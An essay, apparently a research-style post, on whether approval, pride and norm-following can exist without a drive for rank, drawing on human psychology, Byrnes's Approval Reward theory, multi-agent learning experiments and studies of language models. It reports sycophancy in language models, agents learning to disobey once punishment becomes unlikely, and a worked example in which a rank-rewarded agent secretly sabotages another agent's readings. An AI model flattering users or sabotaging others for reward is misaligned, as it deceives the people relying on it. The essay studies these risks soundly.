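Some autistic people seem less affected by an audience, although they follow rules as carefully as anyone. In 2011, Keise Izuma and colleagues found that non-autistic adults gave more to charity when someone was watching, but autistic adults did not. Both groups did better at a simple attention task when watched, so the autistic participants had noticed the observer. In 2014, Yafai, Verrier and Reidy gave 15 autistic and 15 non-autistic children a version of Asch's line test, and the autistic children were much less likely to adopt a wrong answer that most people had supposedly given.

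People who are indifferent to an audience may still care about rules. Yang Hu and colleagues reported in 2021 that autistic adults were more likely than others to turn down money for themselves when accepting it would also benefit a bad cause. The researchers suggest that the autistic adults were applying a rule against serving bad causes.

Other results make the contrast less clear. In 2013, Eilidh Cage and colleagues found that autistic adults gave more to a person who was watching and could later return the favour, although the effect was smaller than in non-autistic adults. Neither group gave more to charity when watched. Autistic people may therefore be able to manage their reputations but do so less often, perhaps because they don't expect it to work or don't guess what the observer is thinking. Many also care enough about being accepted to work hard at hiding their autistic traits.

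Even if autistic adults cared less about their reputations by half a standard deviation on average, and both groups varied equally, about 31% of autistic adults would still care more than the average non-autistic adult. None of these experiments measured a wish for rank. At most, they suggest that people can follow rules with less attention to reputation.

### Why prestige is harder to separate

People high in honesty-humility tend to be fair and have little interest in standing above others, while people high in psychopathy tend to want power but feel little guilt about exploiting others. A single motive is therefore unlikely to drive both the pursuit of dominance and concern for fair treatment, even if both need some minimum level of a motive that everyone has.

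The wish for prestige isn't separate from concern for others' opinions in the same way. The people who most want admiration also most fear losing their reputation, since someone who longs for others' respect will find their contempt painful. People who strongly want prestige but don't mind disapproval would show that the two are separate, but they would be hard to find.

Part of the problem may be that Suessenbach and colleagues' measure of the prestige motive, like Tay and Diener's measure of respect, doesn't separate wanting admiration from wanting more of it than others get. Researchers could separate the two by asking people how they would feel if their friends received the same respect. They might find that only people who want more admiration than others get resemble those who seek dominance.

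## The theory that one reward produces pride, norm-following and status-seeking

Steven Byrnes's theory of Approval Reward would explain why people who want a lot of admiration also tend to dread disapproval. According to the theory, nearly everyone is born with a reward that makes them seek prestige, though nobody is born with a status drive.

### How the brain could reward approval

Byrnes explains the mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026, first published in 2024). He divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and the striatum, starts out random and learns everything a person knows. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that the genes specify, including the reward function.

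Genes can easily build in a reward for sweetness, because the tongue has sensors for sugar. There is no such sensor for admiration. Suppose Sam tells Jon that Ines thinks he has become a good sailor, and Jon is pleased. Jon's cortex represents this news with one of a huge number of learned patterns, and nothing labels that pattern as a sign of admiration. Olga's cortex would represent similar news with a different pattern, so the genes can't simply wire a reward to the right one. Byrnes calls this the *symbol grounding problem*.

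*Neuroscience of human social instincts* sets out his solution in detail. It relies on signals already available to the innate circuits, which detect other people by simple cues such as faces and voices. When Ines turns to look at Jon, these circuits draw his attention to her and, for a fraction of a second, away from the sensations of his own body. Any feeling his cortex represents at that moment is therefore probably one he associates with Ines. Another part of Jon's brain has learned which patterns in his cortex accompany his own pleasure, and it responds to the same patterns now. His innate circuits thus receive a signal for thinking of another person and a signal for pleasure at the same time, which together indicate that the other person seems pleased.

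How this affects Jon depends on whether he sees Ines as a friend or an enemy, and on how much seems to be at stake with her, which his brain registers as a brief jump in arousal. Byrnes gives no equation, but a simple one captures the idea. Let the reward be

*r* = *f* × *a* × *p*,

where *p* is how pleased the other person seems (negative if displeased), *a* is the arousal, and *f* is 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. If Ines's pleasure is 3 and *a* is 2, Jon's reward is 6. The same pleasure in a passing acquaintance, with *a* at 0.5, gives him only 1.5. An enemy's pleasure is unpleasant and an enemy's misery is enjoyable, so the circuit can produce spite as well as compassion.

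The equation so far rewards Jon when a friend feels good for any reason, which Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward in *Social drives 1*. The circuit responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact with Jon, turns to face him or calls out to him, and that person is nearly always thinking about him at the time. Many of his strongest rewards therefore come when people feel good while thinking about him. This is called Approval Reward, and it teaches him to want people to feel good when they think about him.

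The equation has no term for how pleased Ines is with anyone else. If she beams at each of her crewmates in turn, they can all enjoy it fully, so Approval Reward is an absolute social reward. It can still cause rivalry, because Ines can look at only one person at a time. Byrnes once suggested that people get used to being admired and then enjoy only admiration beyond what they expect. This could explain why the desire for status seems to grow with success, even if people don't compare themselves with others.

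Byrnes used to think that people want approval in proportion to how much they like or admire the person giving it. He now thinks the desire depends on how much is at stake with that person, as long as they seem to be a friend. For example, people may care a lot about the approval of a boss they only mildly like. Byrnes's nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about a four-year-old who idolised him. Byrnes also suspects that tall people cause more arousal because they could win a fight. If so, the reward is affected by other people's power, even though it doesn't depend on one's own rank.

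### From credit to norms

The wish for credit follows most directly from this reward. If Jon mends Ines's lamp, she feels good about him, and he enjoys her feeling that way. He learns to do things that please people and to avoid blame. This can amount to a desire to help, but it can also lead him to take credit for Sam's work, pretend not to know who broke the compass, or tell Ines that a bad plan is brilliant.

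People can also feel good about Jon even when he hasn't just done anything for them. If the crew generally like or admire him, they will be glad whenever he appears, so the same reward also leads him to seek prestige.

Norm-following works by association. Ines likes neatly coiled ropes, so if Jon coils his neatly, she comes to associate him with something she likes. It doesn't matter what the norm is. Byrnes says people may try to be honest or ruthless, clean or dishevelled, depending on whom they admire. Thirteen-year-olds copy the norms of seventeen-year-olds and ignore those of forty-year-olds. Rebels usually follow norms too, but they take them from other people, such as film characters.

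Byrnes used to have a second explanation for copying. If Jon likes Ines and often sees her drink black coffee, some of his liking for her might spread to the coffee. Byrnes now thinks this effect would fade. Seeing Ines with her coffee is pleasant, but drinking it alone doesn't bring that reward, so Jon's brain would learn to tell the two apart. On Byrnes's revised account, Jon keeps drinking his coffee black because he wants Ines's approval, even if he only imagines it.

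Enforcing a norm also leads observers to associate the enforcer with it. If Jon scolds Viktor for leaving ropes in a tangle, Ines will associate Jon with tidiness, just as she does when he coils his own ropes.

### Pride as imagined approval

Jon can imagine approval whenever he likes, though the reward is fainter than that of a real compliment. Byrnes thinks most people get into the habit of briefly imagining how they look to others, and wouldn't be surprised if some did it 10,000 times a day. In his theory, pride is often the pleasure this gives them.

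He noticed the habit in himself after someone important to him praised one of his articles. He felt a strong urge to read it again and concluded that he was imagining the other person enjoying each paragraph. Some pride in superiority may work the same way. A man whose friends wear baggy jeans may feel proud as he mocks a stranger's skinny ones because he imagines his friends agreeing and enjoys their approval.

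Byrnes uses the same habit to explain why people identify with only some of their desires. When people think about themselves, they partly see themselves from outside, so desires their friends admire feel better to think about. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers, he will say he meant to go out but got hooked on a silly book. If they admire readers, he will say he meant to read but was too restless. He has the same two desires in both cases, but he regards only the admired one as what he really wants.

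Pride can also begin with a person's own tastes. Byrnes imagines Bob, who loves wine and so is excited by people who know a lot about it. Bob comes to admire them, imagines their approval and takes pride in being a connoisseur, even if none of his friends drink. This helps the theory explain pride in standards that nobody nearby shares. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because Bob's imagined audience will nearly always agree with him. Asking people won't settle whether they are imagining an audience, since Byrnes thinks they often don't notice that they are doing it.

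### Why there may be no status drive to remove

Byrnes also uses the symbol grounding problem to argue against an innate status drive. To want high status as such, a person needs ideas about groups, other people's opinions and relative standing, which the cortex has to learn. These ideas are unlabelled patterns in the cortex, so genes can't tie a reward to them directly, as they can to simpler signals such as pleasure, fear and arousal. Evolution could therefore build in a reward that usually leads people to seek status, but not one for status itself.

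He reached this position in stages, recorded in *Valence & Liking / Admiring*. He first wrote of an innate "status drive", then renamed it a "drive to feel liked / admired" because he thought status-seeking as a whole involved at least two innate drives as well as learned strategies. He has since replaced that with Approval Reward. He used to think people followed norms to be liked, but now thinks the reward leads to norm-following just as directly as it leads to the wish to be liked. By June 2026 he was advising people not to read the older article because he thought little in it was worth keeping.

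If the theory is right, removing Approval Reward would remove the wish for prestige, most pride and much of the motivation to follow norms. The theory allows people to seek the reward in different ways. Someone whose friends despise boasting would seek their approval by being modest, as !Kung hunters may do when they belittle their own kills.

Byrnes attributes dominance to a separate "drive to feel feared". The circuit he suggests resembles the one for approval, but it makes people feel good when someone else seems frightened or submissive, especially someone who is looking at them. Evolution could have favoured such a drive because an animal gets food and mates without fighting when others submit to it. In principle, then, Viktor could stop enjoying people's fear and still enjoy their praise. Byrnes also suspects that some psychopathic people have the drive to feel feared without much Approval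 Reward.

The drive to feel feared shows a limit of the argument from symbol grounding. Submission is a simple signal of rank, so even on Byrnes's assumptions the genes can reward something close to rank. They might also build a crude concern for relative admiration, such as a circuit that makes Jon uncomfortable whenever someone important to him looks pleased while facing away from him. The circuit would misfire when Ines smiled at a sunset, but Byrnes accepts that innate detectors make mistakes. He proposes no such circuit, and there may not be one, but his argument doesn't exclude it. The argument also assumes that the cortex starts without specialised social concepts, which many evolutionary psychologists would dispute.

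### Whether prestige is the real goal

The economist Robin Hanson, the computer scientist Wei Dai and others think that people's real goal is generally prestige, even when they help others or argue for a principle. People who deny this may be sincere, because those who believe in their own good motives make a better impression.

Byrnes rejects this kind of self-deception for the same reason he rejects an innate status goal. He compares it to rewriting the program that trains an image classifier so that the classifier is confused only about the tyres of one model of car. The program contains nothing about tyres that could be changed to do this. He thinks the genes likewise can't make people ignorant of one particular motive. He accepts that people believe things because they would like them to be true, but he thinks we need a better reason to disbelieve someone who says they weren't trying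 to impress anyone.

His second reply is that people do things either because a reward has usually followed within a second or so, or because they consciously have a further goal in mind. Few people think about the long-term benefits of prestige while telling a friend good news, so something about the conversation must be rewarding in itself. This is a good reply to the idea that people are always calculating, but a weaker one to the claim that gaining prestige feels good immediately.

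Finally, Byrnes points out that people sometimes stand by a principle even though they expect everyone to scorn them. They may care more about how a cartoon character would judge them than about what their neighbours will say. This would be a poor way to gain high status. But a defender of the prestige theory can answer that these people hope for admiration later, or from a different group. Byrnes's objection would be stronger if researchers found people who stood by a principle while expecting contempt from everyone they admired, now and in the future.

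Byrnes's first reply also fits poorly with his own theory. He trusts people who say they weren't seeking status, yet he thinks they imagine an audience thousands of times a day without noticing. He can say that overlooking a brief thought is different from having a built-in mechanism that hides it. But under both theories, people have social motives they wouldn't report.

A case where nobody could gain prestige would help separate the theories. Suppose Jon visits a woman who can't form new memories, and nobody else will hear about the visit. He can tell her that her grandson has passed his exams, or he can watch a nurse tell her, and she will be equally happy. If Jon would rather tell her himself, he probably wants her to feel good about him now, since he can gain no lasting prestige. Compassion wouldn't explain the preference. Habit might, because most people he has given good news to remembered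 that he was the one who told them.

### How enforcement begins, and other objections

One objection to Byrnes's theory is that Approval Reward can't explain how people started to enforce norms. Scolding Viktor for being untidy shows Ines that Jon values tidiness only if she already understands that people scold others for breaking rules they value. If nobody had ever punished a breach, nobody would expect approval for punishing one. Compassion for victims could have led people to punish harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

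Byrnes answers with a two-step explanation. First, people get angry for reasons unrelated to norms. If Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth argues for sushi, Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to treat her as an enemy and gets angry. People who see such quarrels learn that anger at someone usually means disliking what that person is doing. Second, once people have learned this, Jon can use anger as a signal. If he is angry with Viktor about the ropes, Ines will conclude that Jon cares about tidy ropes, and Jon expects her to approve.

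This seems plausible, and it agrees with the experiments in which people trusted those who punished selfishness. But Byrnes hasn't worked out how a quarrel turns a friend into an enemy. His answer also makes the first step depend on anger, so Approval Reward isn't the only source of norm enforcement.

Another objection is that people may want admiration only because they have learned how useful it is. Byrnes agrees that this is possible, but he thinks the desire is innate because it appears early and in all cultures, people in the same culture differ in how strongly they feel it, and they can't easily stop caring even when nothing depends on it. A critic objected that he was counting both universality and variation as evidence for the same conclusion. Byrnes replied that variation between cultures usually suggests learning, but variation within a culture suggests that an innate drive is stronger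 in some people, as hunger is. He also asks why only some people would adopt a habit that was useful to everyone.

One answer is that status-seeking isn't equally useful to everyone. A child who sings well gets more out of seeking applause than one who can't hold a tune. People also keep up habits that have stopped being useful, as some people go on saving long after they have enough money. So variation and persistence are weak evidence of an innate drive. The critic also said he had no feelings about status, and Byrnes replied that the drive might be extremely weak in him. That may be true, but then no such person could count as evidence against the theory.

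A third critic said that liking someone and attributing status to them feel different. Many Republicans dislike Barack Obama but still see him as high-status, and a helpful, modest student may be popular without having much status. Byrnes had tried to define status by how good people feel when they think of someone, and this criticism persuaded him to start again. He now describes status as a shared understanding of how far someone can lead without others objecting. People may let someone lead in this way out of admiration or fear.

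The objection still somewhat weakens the idea of a single reward. Sam's friends enjoy his company and Ines's crewmates respect her judgement, so both Sam and Ines have people who feel good about them. If one reward responded to affection and respect in the same way, the two should have similar effects. But in Mahadevan and colleagues' experiments, only higher status made people more narcissistic. Byrnes could say that respect tends to come from people with whom more is at stake, though the experiments weren't designed to test this.

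### What the human evidence supports

Nobody has found the neurons that the theory requires. Byrnes is confident in the division between learning and steering, but calls the specific social circuits he proposes speculative and "oversimplified at best". He guesses that the signal for thinking of another person comes from a small group of cells in the hypothalamus. He suggests that researchers look for these cells by first identifying an innate face detector, then tracing where its output goes and studying each target.

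Some of the behavioural evidence fits this theory well. Leary and Gabriel trace conformity, achievement and efforts to be liked to a single concern with acceptance, and say that embarrassment and guilt often accompany this concern. The dominance motive is only weakly related to the fear of losing one's reputation, as we would expect if being feared and being approved of were separate rewards. Approval less easily explains guilt towards victims who suspect nothing, but Sympathy Reward could account for it.

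Other results fit the theory less well. Two findings, neither of them secure, suggest that testosterone makes men want admired goods more but respond less to an audience. If both are right, the hormone isn't simply strengthening or weakening one reward. People high in honesty-humility are a more serious problem. They care little about status but follow rules about fairness and honesty more carefully than most people, even in private. If a single reward produced both status-seeking and norm-following, one might expect people who seek status more to follow norms more too.

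Byrnes could reply that these people want approval as much as anyone, but admire those who are honest and modest. The trait's questionnaires cover luxury, privilege and special treatment, so someone could score high and still very much want a friend's approval. Researchers could test this by measuring how much equally honest people enjoy sincere praise from someone they admire. If those who barely enjoyed it were as proud of their honesty and followed rules as carefully as the others, pride and norm-following would need some source besides Approval Reward.

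## Artificial agents that learn norms without a reward for rank

Software agents have learned to obey and enforce norms in simulations that never rewarded them for outranking others. This shows that an agent can follow norms without caring about rank. It doesn't show why people follow norms, because these agents are far simpler than people.

### Learning from punishment

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put eight agents at a time in a small two-dimensional world. Each agent earned 4 points for every berry it ate, but berries of one colour were poisonous. A hundred time steps after eating one, an agent started to earn only 1 point per berry. By then it had eaten many other berries, so it couldn't easily learn which had poisoned it. Agents could also zap one another, in which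 case the attacker lost 20 points and the target lost 35.

In some populations, the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour in the eyes of the other agents, and whoever zapped it gained 15 points instead of losing 20. Other populations also had what the researchers call a "silly rule", a second taboo on a harmless berry. A third set had no taboos.

Each agent was a separate neural network that began by acting at random and learned by trial and error to collect more points for itself. Its reward didn't depend on anyone else's score. If all eight agents had earned 100 extra points, each would have gained 100, although their order would have stayed the same. The agents had no built-in preference for obeying rules either, as Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the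 study, points out. They had a reason to obey only if the others punished reliably. Let *q* be the probability of punishment. Ignoring other berries it could have eaten in the same time, an agent profits from eating the harmless taboo berry if

4 > 35*q*,

which means whenever *q* is below about 11%.

Only agents with taboos learned to avoid the poison, and they learned the necessary skills in a regular order. They stopped zapping innocent agents, then got better at zapping offenders, and only then ate fewer taboo berries. The silly rule sped up this learning by giving them more offenders to practise on. Groups that had it earned more in total during the middle of training, even though they gave up points to punish a harmless act. Among the 15 populations with only the poison taboo, those that punished more early in training tended to spend less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79).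 With both taboos the correlation was −0.39, weak enough to be due to chance.

The researchers also put trained agents alone in a room that was empty except for a single berry. The agents still avoided the taboo berries, including the harmless one, although nobody was there to punish them. They resemble the people who waited alone at a red light in Gächter and colleagues' experiment, except that the agents couldn't imagine an audience. But the agents couldn't learn during this test. If their training had continued there, they would probably have discovered that the harmless berry was worth 4 points and started eating it.

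The experimenters supplied the rules and rewarded the agents for enforcing them, so the study doesn't show that norms would arise without such help. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, supplied no rules. In one of their games, sixteen agents planted and ate red, green and blue berries. Each colour grew faster the more common it was, so the group did best by planting only one. But half the agents got double reward for eating red berries and the other half for eating green, and every agent did better by eating while others planted.

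Whenever one agent came within range of another, a public record showed whether it had zapped the other. Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a network that estimated the probability *p* that the group would punish what it saw another agent doing. An agent that zapped someone then received an extra reward of

+*α* if *p* was at least 0.5, or −*β* if *p* was lower.

In most of the experiments *β* was twice *α*, so agents lost more reward by punishing against the group's habits than they gained by punishing in line with them. The bonus works like a wish to punish what one's group punishes. All sixteen agents could earn it at once, so none had to rank below another to get it.

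Groups with this bonus were more likely to settle on one colour, and they earned more in total even after subtracting what they lost by being punished. They zapped each other about as often as groups without the bonus, so the improvement came from a change in how they used punishment. In a second game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, the bonus also raised the group's total. It helped less when agents could learn only from punishments they had seen themselves.

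Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If early, mostly random behaviour favoured blue, the classifiers learned to predict punishment for planting other colours, and the bonus then made that punishment more common. An agent built this way will help maintain whatever norm its group has, good or bad.

Later work has looked more closely at how agents learn what the norms are. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents inferred rules by watching experienced agents, without seeing any punishment or praise. The study doesn't address why an agent would obey them. *Normative Modules* (2024) tested whether an agent built on a language model could recognise an institution whose rules the community didn't enforce. With only one other agent present, it followed the institution anyway, but in larger groups it learned to disobey.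 In *NormGym* (2026), a newcomer to a simulated café or clothing store has to infer a hidden norm from what others do and whom they punish, while doing its own task.

### Learning by completing patterns

An agent might also learn norms without a reward of any kind. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) propose that people decide what to do much as a language model predicts the next word. In their model, people in effect work out what situation they are in, what sort of person they are, and how such a person would normally act there, and then act that way.

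The theory defines norms using two simpler ideas. A *convention* is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, such as saying "hello" when they answer the phone. A *sanction* is anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval, and convention also determines which acts count as sanctions. A behaviour is a *norm* when a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it, or discourages the alternative, across a large group that includes strangers. This is narrower than the everyday meaning. The crew's rule about coiling ropes wouldn't qualify, because only five people who know each other enforce it.

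Leibo and colleagues define sensitivity to conventions by imagining a change to someone's memories. Suppose Jon remembers everyone coiling ropes clockwise (*a*), and we rewrite these memories so that everyone coils them anticlockwise (*b*). If *m* stands for his original memories and *m*′ for the rewritten ones, he is sensitive to the convention if

P(*a* | *m*′) < P(*a* | *m*) and P(*a* | *m*′) < P(*b* | *m*′).

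Jon becomes less likely to coil clockwise and is now more likely to coil anticlockwise. Sensitivity to sanctions works the same way. If we add a memory of Ines scolding Viktor for leaving ropes tangled, Jon becomes less likely to leave his own tangled. Nobody has to scold Jon, and he doesn't have to compare himself with Viktor.

Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people, but claim that we can explain this without assuming that the brain adds up rewards on a single scale. They concede that reward theories can fit the same facts, but argue that their own theory is simpler because nobody has to specify a reward function. The theory also explains how people acquire tastes. For example, someone who has often listened happily to folk music concludes that she is the kind of person who likes it.

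The theory explains how a norm passes from one person to another better than it explains why disapproval matters to people. A language model can learn to avoid condemned acts by reading about people who avoid them, but those people presumably had their own reasons to mind being condemned. The theory also allows for ambition. Leibo and colleagues give "get famous" as an example of a goal someone might reach by asking what a person like them does. An agent that learned this way could pursue status whenever it took on the role of an ambitious person, even though it had never been rewarded for status.

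### Sycophancy and conformity in language models

Language models are the closest existing thing to Leibo and colleagues' pattern-completing agents, although companies also train them with rewards, including human ratings. Many are prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. *How RLHF amplifies sycophancy* (2026), cited in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), attributes part of the problem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on such ratings. According to *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), a paper in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic AI made people less inclined to act prosocially and more dependent on it.

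A sycophantic model looks more like someone seeking approval than someone seeking rank. It can flatter every user equally, and it gives way where a person who wanted to dominate would insist. But it may not be seeking approval either. Like-minded people often talk to each other, so agreement may be the most likely continuation of the text. Or the model may treat the user's opinion as evidence, a possibility raised in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026). Researchers could test this explanation by attributing the same opinion to the user in some conversations and to an equally well-informed stranger in others. A model that treats opinions only as evidence should shift towards the opinion by the same amount in both cases.

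Models also conform to other models, though the best ones do so less than people. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested twelve models on nine tasks. The six that could solve at least 70% of the problems on their own conformed 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for the people in Asch's 1951 experiment. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that the other models found hardest, with an average correlation of 0.48. Similarly, an earlier study by Zhu and colleagues found that conformity rose as accuracy fell across 57 academic subjects, with a correlation of −0.78.

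We would expect this from informational conformity, since a majority's answer is more useful to someone who doesn't know the answer. The comparison between models is less clear. Those that solved more problems tended to conform less, but with only twelve models the correlation of −0.45 could be due to chance. *CONCAT* (2026) reports that models resist more when they start out confident. It also reports that larger models conformed less in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), which introduced the BenchForm conformity test. *CONCAT* criticises such experiments for mostly showing models a unanimous group or a carefully controlled opposition, whereas real groups of agents give a mixture of right and wrong answers.

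None of these results rules out normative conformity. Researchers could easily adapt Deutsch and Gerard's comparison of public and private answers to test for it. They could tell a model in some trials that the other agents will see its answer, and in others that they won't. If the model conformed equally in both, a learned tendency to please the group would be a less likely explanation.

### Whether language models seek standing

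Groups of language models can form hierarchies. In a thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) paired models, gave them cues about their status, and measured how far each moved its ratings towards its partner's. When the models were equally capable, the cues produced a 35-percentage-point difference in how often they deferred. When one model was more capable, capability mattered more than status. Calling the more capable model high-status made it defer less, but didn't make its partner defer more.

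The experiment measured how models respond to a status that someone else has assigned. It did not test whether they try to raise their own status, which Barkett warns could lead AI systems to deceive. A model that defers to a high-status partner may be using status as a clue to competence, as people do when they copy someone prestigious. To look for a rank motive, researchers could test whether a model gives up some accuracy on its task to raise its own status. They would also need to ensure that status brought no other benefit, since a model could seek influence merely to get the task done.

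The instructions given to agents can also introduce ambition into an experiment. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) studies how authority becomes stratified among agents, but its prompt describes each one as "a strategic social agent" and gives it a list of its allies and adversaries and a summary of its perceived social position. If these agents compete for authority, they may only be following the prompt.

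Even without such a prompt, a language model has learned from text by people who wanted status. Its training data includes boasting, office politics and advice on getting promoted, as well as etiquette and law. Language models that follow norms are therefore weaker evidence that norm-following doesn't require human ambition than Köster and colleagues' agents are. Those agents learned by eating berries and being zapped, and had never encountered a human motive. But they followed only a couple of rules about food, while language models can handle the unwritten rules of an office or a funeral. No existing agent can follow such a wide range of norms without having learned from status-seeking humans.

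### Obedience without shame

The berry-eating agents learned to avoid punishment, but nothing suggests that they felt shame. Shame involves some idea of how one looks to others, and the agents had no direct information about that. An agent that broke a taboo lost points when another agent zapped it, but it couldn't see that its own colour had changed. A language model has a great deal of information about how people see one another, and it can write a convincing apology. But it would have learned to do that from the apologies of people who were ashamed, whether or not it felt anything itself.

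The lack of shame would matter in practice if shame keeps people honest when punishment is unlikely. An agent that obeys only because it expects punishment has no lasting reason to obey once the probability of punishment falls low enough, about 11% in the berry world. Habit may keep it obedient for a while, as it did in the empty room, but an agent that keeps learning will tend to discover when it can disobey without being punished. Leibo and colleagues describe a larger version of this problem, in which machines that deal mainly with one another could develop their own norms, perhaps enforcing them by cutting off an offender's data or computing power. If people couldn't sanction these machines, the machines' norms could drift away from human values.

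One remedy is to make breaking a rule unpleasant in itself. If an agent loses *k* points for every breach, whether or not anyone notices, it profits from the harmless taboo berry only if

4 > 35*q* + *k*.

With *k* above 4, the agent would leave the berry alone even if nobody could ever punish it. This penalty doesn't depend on rank or approval, so it would give a machine something like respect for the rule. But the agent still has to learn which rules deserve the penalty. If it learned them from a group that had settled on blue berries, it would keep planting blue ones even in private. People can also deliberately teach a machine bad norms. In 2016, some users coordinated to train Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, to say offensive things. Tay had no way to judge which users to trust. If it had also had an internal penalty for breaking the norms it learned, it would have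 been harder to correct.

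## Rewarding an artificial agent for approval but not for rank

A programmer could reward a machine for people's approval as well as penalise it for breaking rules. Whether the machine then competes with other agents depends on the reward formula and on how people give approval.

### Absolute, relative and rank rewards

Suppose the boat now carries three software agents: a navigator, a weather forecaster and a quartermaster that orders supplies. Let *a* be the crew's approval of an agent, out of ten. The navigator has 6, the forecaster 5 and the quartermaster 4. A programmer could reward each agent for

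- *a* itself (an absolute reward),
- *a* − *m*, where *m* is the average approval of the other two (a relative reward), or
- the number of agents it beats, with a tie counting as half (a rank reward).

The forecaster can improve its forecasts, which would raise its own approval by 1, or secretly corrupt the navigator's depth readings, which would lower the navigator's approval by 3. The table shows how much each act would add to the forecaster's reward.

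| Reward | Better forecasts | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 1 | 0 |
| Relative | 1 | 1.5 |
| Rank | 0.5 | 1 |

The forecaster's relative reward starts at 0, because its score of 5 equals the average of the others' scores, 6 and 4. Better forecasts would raise its score to 6 and its relative reward to 1, but sabotage would lower the others' average to 3.5 and raise the relative reward to 1.5. With a rank reward, better forecasts would only tie the forecaster with the navigator, while sabotage would put it first. Honest work earns more than sabotage only with the absolute reward.

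Giving the comparison less weight reduces the incentive to sabotage. If the reward is *a* − *km*, better forecasts add 1 and sabotage adds 1.5*k*, so sabotage adds more only when *k* is above 2/3. But sabotage adds something whenever *k* is above zero, so a forecaster that couldn't improve its forecasts any further would still have a reason to corrupt the readings.

Leaving the comparison out of the reward doesn't remove the incentive to sabotage if approval is scarce. Suppose the crew have only 15 points' worth of attention to give, and the other two agents share equally whatever the navigator loses. Sabotage now leaves the navigator with 3, the forecaster with 6.5 and the quartermaster with 5.5. Even with an absolute reward, the forecaster gains 1.5, more than it would gain from better forecasts. When the total is fixed, an agent's relative reward rises and falls with its absolute reward,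 so it would make the same choices with either.

So the programmer also has to consider how people give approval. If the forecaster gains a share *s* of the 3 points the navigator loses, sabotage earns it more than better forecasts when *s* is more than a third. When the crew votes for the best agent of the day, one agent gains approval when another loses it. If the crew rates each agent's work separately against a fixed standard, much less of the navigator's loss should pass to the forecaster.

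### Whether brains compare social rewards

Byrnes's Approval Reward is absolute, but if human brains also compare social rewards, a programmer who copied them closely would copy the comparison too.

The brain's response to money seems to depend partly on what other people get. In *Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum* (2007), Klaus Fliessbach and colleagues put pairs of men in neighbouring scanners and paid them for correct answers in a simple estimation task. Changing one man's pay changed the response in the other's ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum. HealthDay's *Social Comparison Important in Brain's Reward Processing* reports that the response was stronger when a man earned more than his partner. In *Medial prefrontal cortex and striatum mediate the influence of social comparison*, Bault, Joffily and colleagues (2011) found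 that the striatum was also more active when people won more in a lottery than someone else did. According to *The envious brain* (2010), when people who had lost money learned that another player had lost more, activity in the ventral striatum could rise to about the level of a real gain.

Yaple and Yu (2020), in *Upward and downward comparisons across monetary and status domains*, combined 39 studies of comparisons about money with 23 about status. In both sets, comparisons with someone worse off activated the striatum, while comparisons with someone better off activated areas associated with losses. But in many of the status studies, participants looked at faces or read profiles of strangers and received no approval.

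Another person's result can also affect how people judge their own. *Increased default mode network activation in depression and social anxiety* describes an experiment in which people who had answered correctly showed more activity in the caudate, another part of the striatum, when the other person was wrong than when both were right. They may have enjoyed being ahead, or concluded that the question was hard and been pleased to have got it right.

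The evidence on approval itself mostly concerns its absolute amount. In Korn, Fan and colleagues' *Cultural influences on social feedback processing of character traits* (2014), German and Chinese participants played Monopoly in groups of five, then saw what they believed were the other players' ratings of their character. Participants' finishing positions in the game were unrelated to how they rated themselves or responded to the ratings. Korn and colleagues also describe earlier findings that the ventral striatum responds more to more positive ratings, such as "extremely helpful" rather than "somewhat helpful".

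Meshi, Morawetz and Heekeren (2013), in *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self*, came closer to a comparison. They showed 31 people compliments about themselves and about another participant, supposedly from reviewers who had watched their interviews. People whose nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, responded much more to their own compliments than to the other person's tended to use Facebook more. But participants saw the two sets of compliments separately, so the experiment can't show whether a compliment is less enjoyable when someone else gets a better one.

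Recordings from single neurons give some reason to think that a reward signal could leave out comparison with others. For *A neuronal reward inequity signal in primate striatum* (2015), Báez-Mendoza, van Coeverden and Schultz recorded from 152 neurons in the striatum while two monkeys sat face to face and received varying amounts of juice. They tested whether each neuron's activity depended on the monkey's own juice, on how much less it got than the other monkey, or on how much more. Sixty neurons had responses that depended only on the monkey's own juice, 31 had responses that depended only on the inequality, and 34 had responses that depended on both. Some neurons could be in more than one group because their responses could change during the task.

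With six moments per neuron, this makes 912 tests, of which about 46 should have come out positive by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Báez-Mendoza and colleagues found 186 responses, so most are probably real, though some of the 36 that depended only on inequality may not be. Absolute and relative reward therefore seem to be partly separate in the monkey striatum, at least for juice.

People's dislike of being behind may also be connected with sabotage. *Overlapping and distinct representations of advantageous and disadvantageous inequality* (2014) reports that the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, responded more strongly to being behind in people who spent more of their own money to reduce others' payoffs.

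### Comparisons that help a group

A comparison in an agent's reward needn't be a wish for rank. In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues gave artificial agents the reward

*r* − *αE* − *βG*,

where *r* is the agent's own reward from eating apples, *E* is the average amount by which others are ahead of it, and *G* is the average amount by which it is ahead of others. An agent with a high *α* finds it unpleasant to be behind, as an envious person does. An agent with a high *β* finds it unpleasant to be ahead, which is the opposite of wanting rank.

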